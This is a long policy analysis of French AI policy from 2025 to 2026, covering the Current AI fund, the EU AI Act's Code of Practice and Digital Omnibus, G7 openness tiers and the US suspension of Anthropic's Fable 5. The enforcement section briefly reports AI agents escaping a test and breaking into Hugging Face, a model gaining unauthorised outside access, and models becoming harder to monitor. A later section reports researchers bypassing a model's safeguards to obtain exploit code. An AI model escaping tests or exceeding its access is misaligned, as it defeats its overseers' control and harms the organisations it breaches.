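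The delay is understandable for an organisation that spent its first eleven months without a permanent head. It also isn't unusual by the standards of French public spending, where payments for open "digital commons" have been slow too. But new models come out every few months, so a fund that takes years to choose its projects may pay for tools that suit older models.

### The device and the chatbot

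Current AI developed its first product, Sunno Sutra, with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology division. People talk to the handheld device in Indian languages, and it works without an internet connection. The partners unveiled it at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. They described it as a reference platform and published the design so that others could adapt it. A device like this needs a downloadable model small enough to run on cheap hardware.

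To find uses for the device, they started the VYOMA Innovation Challenge, NewsX reported. Twenty teams will receive developer kits and advice, and can propose applications for farming, health care, schools or public services, or try to make the device smaller and more efficient. The winners can get prizes worth up to 8 million rupees (under $100,000) and a chance to have central or state government departments use their work. How many people use the device will probably depend more on those departments than on Current AI.

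The chatbot, Alpha Chat, is a prototype that Current AI showed in Geneva in 2026. It is the first stage of AI Potluck, a twelve-month project to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, the team built the prototype in seven weeks with help from open-source developers around the world. By the end of October 2026 the project had released a second version, which it advertised with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." (AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*).

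Unlike some commercial chatbots, Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have used, watch which tools the software uses during a conversation, and delete all their data with one click. Because the components are open, a school or ministry that distrusts the operator could run its own copy.

The underlying model is Apertus, developed by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre. Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation that compared open-weight models on the origin of their data, their openness, their governance and how well they handled many languages. Raw capability wasn't among the listed criteria. That makes sense for a demonstration of open components, but a public chatbot has to compete for users who can get much stronger models for free.

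### What kind of openness this is

The Swiss developers of Apertus published its weights, training data, code and methods so that others could reproduce the model. Publishing this much is unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Current AI mostly supports the parts that companies leave out when they publish only weights.

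These parts also carry different risks. An attacker gains little from open tools for auditing a model, or from a small model that answers questions about crops in Marathi, even if someone removes its refusals. Tisné told Kahn that small models use less energy and are easier to deploy safely, though the risks he was talking about were bias and discrimination.

Data sets need more care. A hospital that publishes patient records can't recall them, just as Meta couldn't recall LLaMA, and the patients may suffer for it. Tisné and the signatories of the letter therefore want access that protects privacy, which will often mean letting approved researchers query the data without downloading it. So the fund already accepts that some valuable things shouldn't be open to everyone. Biological data could pose a second problem, since data that helps researchers design medicines might also help train a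 model useful for designing pathogens. Limits based on a model's size would miss this risk, because a specialised biology model can be small.

### Tisné's case for "non-aligned" AI

Tisné set out the wider argument for this kind of openness in Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), just before the Delhi summit. He divides AI into four layers: infrastructure (chips and cloud services), models, data, and applications. Only the United States and China can hope to control all four. He argues that other countries shouldn't try, because building everything at home would cost too much and duplicate work.

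He proposes a different measure of sovereignty, in which a country is fragile if it depends on the decisions of a few suppliers and resilient if it can replace them. He argues that governments should therefore sort the layers into those they must have at home, those where they can accept foreign suppliers for now, and those they should open and share with other middle-sized powers. He borrows the term "non-aligned" from the countries that avoided taking sides in the Cold War, and notes that it is unrelated to "alignment" in AI safety.

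The argument depends on Tisné's claim that models are becoming commodities. He says that several models would serve most public purposes equally well, and that good local data and a well-designed application are what matter. Mozilla's figures mostly support him. In September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much to use. But the top four models on the index were all closed, and open models reached the level needed for long tasks about four months after closed ones. Tisné acknowledges that differences at the frontier are important.

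He says less about where open models will come from. Good ones are plentiful largely because a few companies, many of them Chinese, choose to give them away, and those companies could stop. Apertus is a partial answer, since public institutions trained it and can train a successor. But keeping a public model within even a few months of the frontier would take far more computing power than the fund plans to buy.

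Tisné also complains that discussions of sovereignty focus too much on "bricks and mortar" such as data centres, which are necessary but not sufficient. He doesn't name France, but most of Macron's €109 billion was for this kind of infrastructure. Macron and Tisné wanted different things from Current AI. Macron hoped it would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", while Tisné calls the completely national stack a myth.

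### Google's money

In the same article, Tisné says that AI can only serve local needs by "breaking out of the monopolistic orbit of technology giants". Google, one of those giants, is a core partner in his fund. An organisation that depends on Google may hesitate to pay for an audit that embarrasses the company or a product that takes its customers. Google could also gain from the fund's work without influencing it, because Google can use public data sets as easily as a start-up can.

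Bdeir has replied that the backers are funders rather than investors, which means that Google can't demand profits or sell its stake. But a funder that can decline to renew a grant still has influence, and Current AI has yet to raise most of its $2.5 billion.

The fund's choices so far are better evidence of independence. Its chatbot contains no Google model, and the stated aim is a "public option" for AI, a phrase Americans use for a state health insurer that competes with private ones. But a prototype chatbot doesn't threaten Google's business. Paying for an unflattering audit of Gemini, Google's own model, would be stronger evidence, and Current AI could do that more easily if France and the foundations gave it enough money to manage without Google.

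### Would limits on the largest open models affect it?

Limits on the largest models would have little direct effect on the fund's work, because data sets and auditing tools aren't models, and a model that runs offline on a handheld device has to be small.

Apertus is the largest model involved. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, it comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. By the formula in the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens of training. The developers used about 15 trillion for the first version:

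6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 63% of the threshold, so a larger successor could cross it. The upper-tier duties would add work for a university team but wouldn't forbid the release. The team should easily meet the lighter duties that apply below the threshold, since it publishes its data and respects copyright holders' opt-outs. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* advertises the model as built to meet the Act's requirements.

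Limits could still affect the fund indirectly. If fewer large models were open, developers would have fewer to distil into small ones, and tools for open models would have fewer uses. A fixed threshold would also eventually cover ordinary public-interest models. This last problem is the most serious, but it is a reason to raise the threshold over time rather than to have none.

Current AI therefore gives the French government little reason to oppose limits on the most capable open models. The benefits that Macron and Tisné promised from it, in health, education and neglected languages, come mostly from data, tools and fairly small models. Arguments about competing with American companies are separate and have more to do with Mistral. To protect what Current AI supports now, France would need only light rules for open models below the frontier, and the AI Act already provides such rules.

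## March 2025 to August 2026: France and the application of the AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't specify how. The Commission wanted a Code of Practice to fill in the details before these duties began in August 2025. France had asked for a lenient application when it approved the law in February 2024, so it had an obvious opportunity to reopen the fight over rules on models, but it mostly fought over another issue.

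### What the safety chapter asks

The Commission left the drafting to independent experts, who took comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Three people chaired the work on safety: Matthias Samwald on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, on governance. Bengio had led the scientific report that France kept at the margins of its summit. Five months after the summit, the experts' text covered the severe risks missing from the Paris declaration, and companies would use it to show they were obeying a binding law.

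The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had two commitments for developers of all general-purpose models and 16 more for developers of models with systemic risk. The final safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reduced the 16 to ten, partly by merging them. It came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began.

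A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will judge its models. For each model, it must then examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with serious cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. It tests the model for these risks and normally brings in outside evaluators. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

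The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The code's weak point is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but the code has no common threshold of the kind that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose before the Paris summit. Still, signing requires a good deal more of a company than a model card does, because the company has to write its criteria down before it knows the test results, and the AI Office can read them.

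### What it means for open models and small firms

Only the code's copyright chapter applies to developers of open models below the systemic-risk tier. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already exempted them from the transparency chapter, and the safety chapter does not apply to them either.

Above that tier, there are no separate rules for open models, but the drafters did take them into account. A developer must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them. It doesn't have to protect them if a more capable model is already available for download, since a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker one. One company's open release can therefore remove this duty for every company with a less capable model.

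The chapter's requirements for safeguards are much harder on open models. Safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and the developer has to take into account how it plans to release the model. This answers a question that the Commission's guidelines left open. A developer can't test a model with its refusals in place, find it harmless and publish the weights if anyone could quickly train the refusals away. The chapter also lists withholding the weights at first as a possible safeguard. A company could sell access for a few months, watch how people misuse the model, and then publish the weights if the results were reassuring.

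None of this bans open models, and a developer whose model has no dangerous capabilities can publish it without difficulty. But if a developer publishes a dangerous model straight away, the code gives the AI Office a reason to ask why.

Small companies got less than their advocates wanted. The drafters accepted that small and mid-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply, including exemptions from some reporting, and invited them to ask the AI Office for help, but didn't excuse them from testing. This seems right, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if only 50 people built it. Mistral has probably outgrown these concessions, since the EU's category of "small mid-caps" normally ends at 750 employees and €150 million of turnover.

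### Mistral's signature

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed, along with the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and TotalEnergies. They wanted to delay the rules on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those on high-risk uses, due in August 2026. Start-up founders and investors made a similar appeal around the same time. On 4 July, the Commission replied to the companies that there would be no pause.

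About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the code. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral, the French open-source software company LINAGORA, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which had fought the rules alongside Mistral in 2023. The nonprofit laboratory Kyutai isn't on the list, though the law may not cover it if it publishes purely for research.

Mensch's two signatures are less contradictory than they look. He would have preferred no duties in 2025, but once the Commission had refused a delay, they would apply whether or not Mistral signed the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories benefit from "increased trust". The Commission also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the code if they were slow to implement all of it in the first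 year. For a company that sells to banks and ministries, refusing to sign would have meant more legal work and a worse reputation.

Companies that release their models' weights were generally much less willing to sign the code. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta was the most notable company to refuse as of January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't signed either. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta argued that the code went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty. But Mistral signed the whole code and kept publishing weights, which is decent evidence that a company can do both.

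It helped that Mistral had little to do at once. A model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 doesn't have to comply until August 2027, which covers Mistral Large 2, the company's closest case to the systemic-risk threshold by then. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token. With the smaller number in the Commission's formula, training would cross 10^25 operations at:

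10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

Mistral hasn't published the number of tokens. The largest figure among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

### Which rules France asked to delay

French ministers concentrated on delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or helps run critical infrastructure. They didn't join the industry's call to delay the rules on models. On 18 November 2025, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hosted a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, where their governments asked for a twelve-month postponement of the high-risk rules. Macron also repeated his appeal for Europe to stop being merely a customer of American and Chinese companies.

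They had a practical argument, because companies were supposed to follow European technical standards to comply with the high-risk rules, and the standards bodies were running late. A hospital supplier would have had to meet legal requirements in August 2026 without knowing what the authorities would accept as proof. The high-risk rules would also have affected many more French companies than the rules on models, since companies like Airbus, BNP Paribas and Carrefour use AI but don't train frontier models.

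Still, this was an odd position for France, which in November 2023 had insisted, with Germany and Italy, that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI and leave models to codes of conduct. Two years later it was asking to postpone the rules on uses while those on models went ahead. Cédric O, who regretted the postponement, stayed closer to the original argument. If France had really believed in 2023 that the risks lay in the applications, it should have been more eager to regulate them. It wanted lighter rules throughout the two years, and its principle changed depending on which rules were about to apply.

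France and Germany also wanted a higher systemic-risk threshold for models, which would have been more useful to Mistral than a delay. If the threshold rose tenfold, to 10^26 operations, Mistral Large 3 would have to be trained on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach it, and the company could publish its best models for years without the safety duties.

### The Digital Omnibus

The day after the Berlin summit, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. It must have written the text before the summit, so Macron and Merz were supporting a plan the Commission had already drawn up. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

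The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, less than a week before the AI Act's high-risk rules would have started. The law did little to delay the rules for models, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause.

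| Rules | Original start | What France asked for | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | A higher threshold for systemic risk | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 12 months' delay | December 2027, a delay of 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 12 months' delay | August 2028, a delay of 12 months |

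France therefore got the delay it wanted and somewhat more. The exemption for open models, the safety duties and the 10^25 threshold did not change.

A few amendments still matter to people who work with open models. A start-up that adapts one of Mistral's models to screen job applicants now has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such tools have commonly used open image models. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't avoid the ban, because the AI Act's open-source exemption for systems doesn't cover banned practices. The ban applies to systems rather than models, so people who package an open model into a "nudify" app are most clearly at risk.

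Another amendment moves enforcement for certain systems built on general-purpose models to the Commission's AI Office, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, is one of them, so the Commission will normally supervise it instead of the French authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists the AI Office's larger role among the main changes. Accepting this was notable for a government that had spent 2023 trying to keep binding rules away from Mistral's models, although the change spares the company from dealing with 27 national regulators.

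### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026. The week before, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The unit is small compared with the companies it has to examine, but the AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

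The Commission sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "simple request for information" was less simple than its name suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, after first approaching them informally or failing to find their training-data summaries, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted it.

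The safety questions followed incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases. This is probably because the OpenAI incident happened during testing, and no court has settled whether the Act applies to models before their release.

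The Commission went back to both companies in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Three groups, including the Paris-based safety organisation CeSIA, wrote to EU leaders that month to ask for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their computing and test results, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

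By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or the withdrawal of any model. It can't immediately fine a company that ignores a simple request, because it has to send a second, stricter one first. Four months is also a short time for a new regulator to build a case it could defend in court.

The questions show that enforcement is still far from reaching open models. According to Euractiv, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Theft and monitoring are problems for a company that keeps its weights private. The Commission has not publicly asked anyone how they decided that weights were safe to publish, which is the obvious question for an open developer. So the Commission has not yet enforced the safety rules against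 the kind of release France wants to encourage.

### Supervision in France and INESIA's means

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems and banned uses, but have no power over general-purpose models themselves. In September 2025, the French government chose to divide this supervision among more than a dozen existing bodies. The consumer protection and fraud directorate, DGCCRF, coordinates them, while the data protection authority, CNIL, and the media regulator, Arcom, cover uses close to their ordinary work. The enterprise directorate represents France on AI rules in the EU's board of national governments and also promotes the country's AI industry.

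Member states were supposed to name a single contact point for market supervision by 2 August 2025. Only eight had notified the Commission by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The delay to the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, gives the rest more time.

France also created an authority called Ariane in 2026. It oversees the state's own use of AI and computing and takes over the work of the government's digital directorate, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*. It doesn't supervise companies under the AI Act.

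The technical work falls to INESIA and its members. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* presents INESIA as France's contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes. By the summer of 2025, French evaluators had taken part in the network's joint tests of AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cybersecurity risks. These exercises were useful mostly for learning how to test models in several languages and get comparable results. More work would be needed to decide whether a particular French model is safe to publish.

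On 22 September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI's safety and reliability, funded through France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That equals a little over a third of the €36 million the national strategy had set aside for such work. Research programmes take years to produce methods that a regulator can use.

Demand for evaluations has grown faster. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI, another member of INESIA, has received so many requests to assess products containing AI that it sought an outside contractor to check its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Seeking outside review is good practice, but it also suggests that, 19 months after INESIA's launch, one of its most experienced members was still working out how to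 evaluate these products.

In June 2026, the prime minister promised €655 million for AI. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, couldn't clearly find the money in the 2027 budget bill, which has no article on AI. It may be part of larger budget lines.

### Acceptance or low cost

France opposed any binding rules on foundation models in November 2023, but it has arguably come to accept them. It didn't publicly ask to delay the rules in 2025, though dozens of large companies, including Mistral, wanted it to. That August, the board on which all 27 EU governments sit found the Code of Practice adequate, with its chapter on weapons and loss of control intact. France then let the Omnibus pass without using it to reopen the rules on models, and it has begun to fund research on evaluation.

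The other reading is that the rules turned out to place little burden on French firms. The duties on open models below the top tier are light. Mistral's older models have until 2027 to comply, and its newer ones are near the threshold for the top tier but not clearly over it. The companies under pressure from the AI Office are OpenAI and Anthropic, and French ministers have no reason to mind that. Since the loss of access to American models in June 2026, ministers have also had more urgent worries than the AI Act.

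The second reading fits better, mainly because France worked to raise the threshold that determines whether Mistral has to test for severe risks, while mostly leaving the other rules on models alone. Falling computing costs are a reasonable argument for a higher threshold. A government that believed safety testing was necessary could make that argument too, but it would want to replace the threshold with something that still caught dangerous models, such as tests of what they can do. Publicly, France has pushed harder for a higher threshold than for such tests.

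Companies may still come to accept the rules because complying with them costs little. A company that has written a safety framework, hired evaluators and learned to deal with the AI Office has less to gain from abolishing the rules, and might even want its Chinese competitors to have to follow them. Mistral and the French government will find out how much they object to the rules when a French model is clearly above the threshold and the company wants to publish its weights.

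## May to September 2026: loss of access to American models and the G7 text on openness

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and used it to promote a common vocabulary for open models, which the group's digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May. On 12 June, the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. For the rest of the summer, French ministers talked more about access to AI than about openness.

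### Four principles and four tiers

In the *Vision on AI Openness*, the ministers of the G7 (2026) wrote that "openness has delivered great benefits for G7 economies and beyond". They counted value for money, innovation and "strategic digital autonomy" among those benefits, and agreed on four principles:

- the communities that build and use open technology shape what openness means, and governments should work with them
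- openness is a spectrum, not a yes-or-no property
- it depends on several elements, such as weights, code and data
- anyone who calls an AI "open" should state which elements are available and under what restrictions

The last principle is aimed at "open washing", or marketing a model as more open than it is. The ministers proposed four tiers to help people describe models accurately.

| Tier | What the developer releases for free | Licence | Example |
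|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, all training data | Open source | Probably Apertus |
| Open Source AI | The same, with a detailed description of any data that can't be shared | Open source | Rare among well-known models |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run the model | Open source | Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run the model | Restricts use | Mistral Large 2, Meta's Llama |

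The G7 text was a modest success for France. The declaration at France's 2025 summit had promoted open models without defining them, and the United States and Britain hadn't signed it. As G7 members, both agreed to the new text, which praised openness and defined its degrees. But the text is only a "non-binding reference".

The tiers conflate how much a developer releases with what the licence allows. Bloom's developers released much more than weights, but Bloom would be in the bottom tier because its licence forbids certain uses. So would any model whose licence bans use for weapons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, the developer of such a model might keep the AI Act's open-source exemption. The loss is small, because licence terms seldom stop anyone who means harm.

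The ministers were more cautious about safety. They acknowledged that "openness should be assessed in light of issues such as dual-use concerns" (that a technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends), and also mentioned security vulnerabilities and supply chain risks. They left the details to future work, in which they wanted to examine the risks of AI "that is not fully open", including malicious use. That wording is strange, because publishing the training data and code as well as the weights doesn't make a model any harder to misuse.

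The four tiers are nearly equivalent for preventing misuse, since all include the weights. A small model that answers questions about crops and a model that can break into banks would get the same label if their developers released the same elements under the same licence. The typology is useful for buyers and researchers, but a government that wanted to limit dangerous open models would need a separate measure of their capabilities.

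### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations to defend software against attack. On the evening of 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

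The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied French users a capability they could have got from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim.

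The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. American organisations had begun to regain access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners. Anthropic had added a filter to Fable that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

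The suspension is good evidence for the main practical argument for open weights. Anthropic's French customers lost a tool overnight through no fault of their own and had no way to appeal. A French company running a downloaded model could have kept using it, whatever Washington ordered.

However, the American government could recall Fable, and Anthropic could repair it for every user within three weeks, only because the weights were private. If the flaw had been serious, people would have been glad of that power. The AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, so France can't consistently object to all such powers. It has a stronger objection to Washington using its power abruptly, on the basis of nationality and without a public explanation. Anthropic similarly accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted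 a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### "Extremely dangerous"

Roland Lescure, the economy minister, answered three questions about AI in the National Assembly on 16 June. In his first answer (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*), he called the order a thunderclap that might backfire on the Americans. He argued for a European "third way" between no regulation and thoughtless regulation. In another answer (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle*), he complained that AI regulation had gone from the Wild West to utter nonsense.

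Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, compared the choice facing France to Charles de Gaulle's decision to build a nuclear bomb. Lescure agreed with the comparison, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*. He described Fable 5 as very powerful, potentially very useful and "extremely dangerous", because somebody could use it against France or France could lose access to it.

Lescure's remark was a change of tone. French organisers had left severe risks out of the declaration at the Paris summit sixteen months earlier, while Lescure, the economy minister, told deputies that a commercial model was dangerous in itself. But he used the danger as a reason to build a French equivalent, and didn't discuss whether its developer should publish the weights.

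He called for "sovereign" AI in all three answers and did not mention open models in any of them. Sovereignty and openness overlap less than French officials sometimes imply. A closed Mistral model running in a French data centre is sovereign but not open, while an open Chinese model is not French. The June order strengthened the case for models that no foreign government can switch off, but open weights are only one way to get them.

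Some French observers thought the government already had enough plans. Electron Libre argued that Europe lacked technological results, and noted that the order came only days after the Commission presented a new package on technological sovereignty.

### The Council's argument about who gains

On 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* (2026). The analysis treats the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch", a remote cut-off that Europeans had long feared. It gives two earlier examples: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under sanctions.

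The Council thought Washington now regarded language models as strategic assets and was acting partly to stop Chinese laboratories from training their own models on the outputs of American ones. It feared that AI would change from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource controlled by a few companies and governments. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind Current AI, whose founder, Martin Tisné, had argued a few months earlier that models were becoming commodities. After June his view seemed less likely to be true of the most capable models, although it still held for the small ones his fund mostly uses.

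The French AI and Digital Council observed that distrust of open-weight models was growing, both in the American government and among researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. More contentiously, it attributed this distrust to a strategy by the largest technology companies, which it said exaggerate the danger of advanced AI so that only a handful of firms can have it and keep the control and the revenue. In a summary of its note, the Council wrote that the "existential risk" narrative "serves to justify the locking down of the most advanced models".

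Companies that sell closed models would gain if governments restricted open ones. In July, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting "the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His statement supports the Council's suspicion about the companies, but it weakens the Council's portrayal of the American government as distrustful of open weights, because one of the president's advisers was defending them.

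The claim that firms spread fear for profit explains less about the researchers, since Hinton left Google in 2023 and Yoshua Bengio is an academic. The large companies were not united either, as Meta spent years giving away the weights of its best models. Even if some firms do spread fear for profit, only testing a given model can show whether it can help someone attack a hospital.

The Council also wrote of the "alleged danger" of the most advanced models, yet called losing access to Mythos a "first-order vulnerability" for Europe's cybersecurity. Mythos is valuable to defenders because it finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert, and attackers would want it for the same reason. Someone can doubt that Mythos is that good, or worry about who has it, but it's hard to believe both that Europe badly needs the model and that publishing a similar one would be harmless.

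The Council's argument about audits was stronger. Outside researchers can examine a model much more thoroughly if they have its weights, and free tools against child abuse and disinformation depend on open components. These tools don't require a frontier model, though, so limits on the most capable models would not affect most of them.

The Council recommended that European governments and companies buy more European technology, recruit foreign developers affected by the American restrictions, and devote public computing power to frontier research. It warned that American services hosted in France could still be cut off, which was awkward for a government that had celebrated €109 billion of data-centre investment. None of its proposals would require the resulting European models to be open.

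### Evian and the "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron led talks on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, and that he had discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reported that the partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences.

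Macron argued that sharing its cutting-edge AI was in America's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment. He expected progress within weeks. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

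The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) doesn't include the scheme. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to study the technology's risks and opportunities, and cyber experts to share more information. The statement doesn't mention open models, although the digital ministers had praised them less than three weeks earlier.

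At his closing press conference, Macron went further than the joint statement. In the official English transcript, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026), he said that governments had to regulate frontier models better to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. He wanted democracies to set common standards and said ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

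In Evian, Macron wanted to regulate the models themselves, whereas in 2023 his government had argued that only their uses needed binding rules. This was easier for him because the models were American, and he didn't specify whether the rules should be binding. But his reason, that some people should not have these models at all, applies to French models too.

Asking for access to closed models is compatible with promoting open ones. French banks and agencies need the best tools to find flaws before attackers do, and in June 2026 those tools were closed and American. Open models, even if somewhat weaker, are a fallback when access fails. They also improve France's bargaining position, since Macron's warning that customers would leave is only persuasive if those customers have an alternative. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) concluded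 that the G7 members intended to pursue independence and cooperation at the same time, and left open whether this could last.

The two policies would conflict if French open models caught up with American ones. A trusted-partner scheme only works if the partners keep the technology from outsiders. Diplomatic sources told The National (2026) that the scheme would help stop China from catching up with American and European technology. If a French company published weights as capable as Mythos, Chinese laboratories and criminals could download them the same day. Washington could then reasonably object to sharing its models with France.

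Other countries were looking for alternatives too. The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that the Canadian company Cohere, whose chief executive also attended, had bought Aleph Alpha earlier in the year. Aleph Alpha was one of the two European companies at the centre of the 2023 campaign against the AI Act's rules on models.

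### €655 million and a chatbot for civil servants

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced his response on 16 June, the day before the leaders discussed AI. The France 2030 plan would spend another €655 million on AI, covering infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industrial sectors, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). The domestic intelligence service would also replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. Lecornu said France must not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026).

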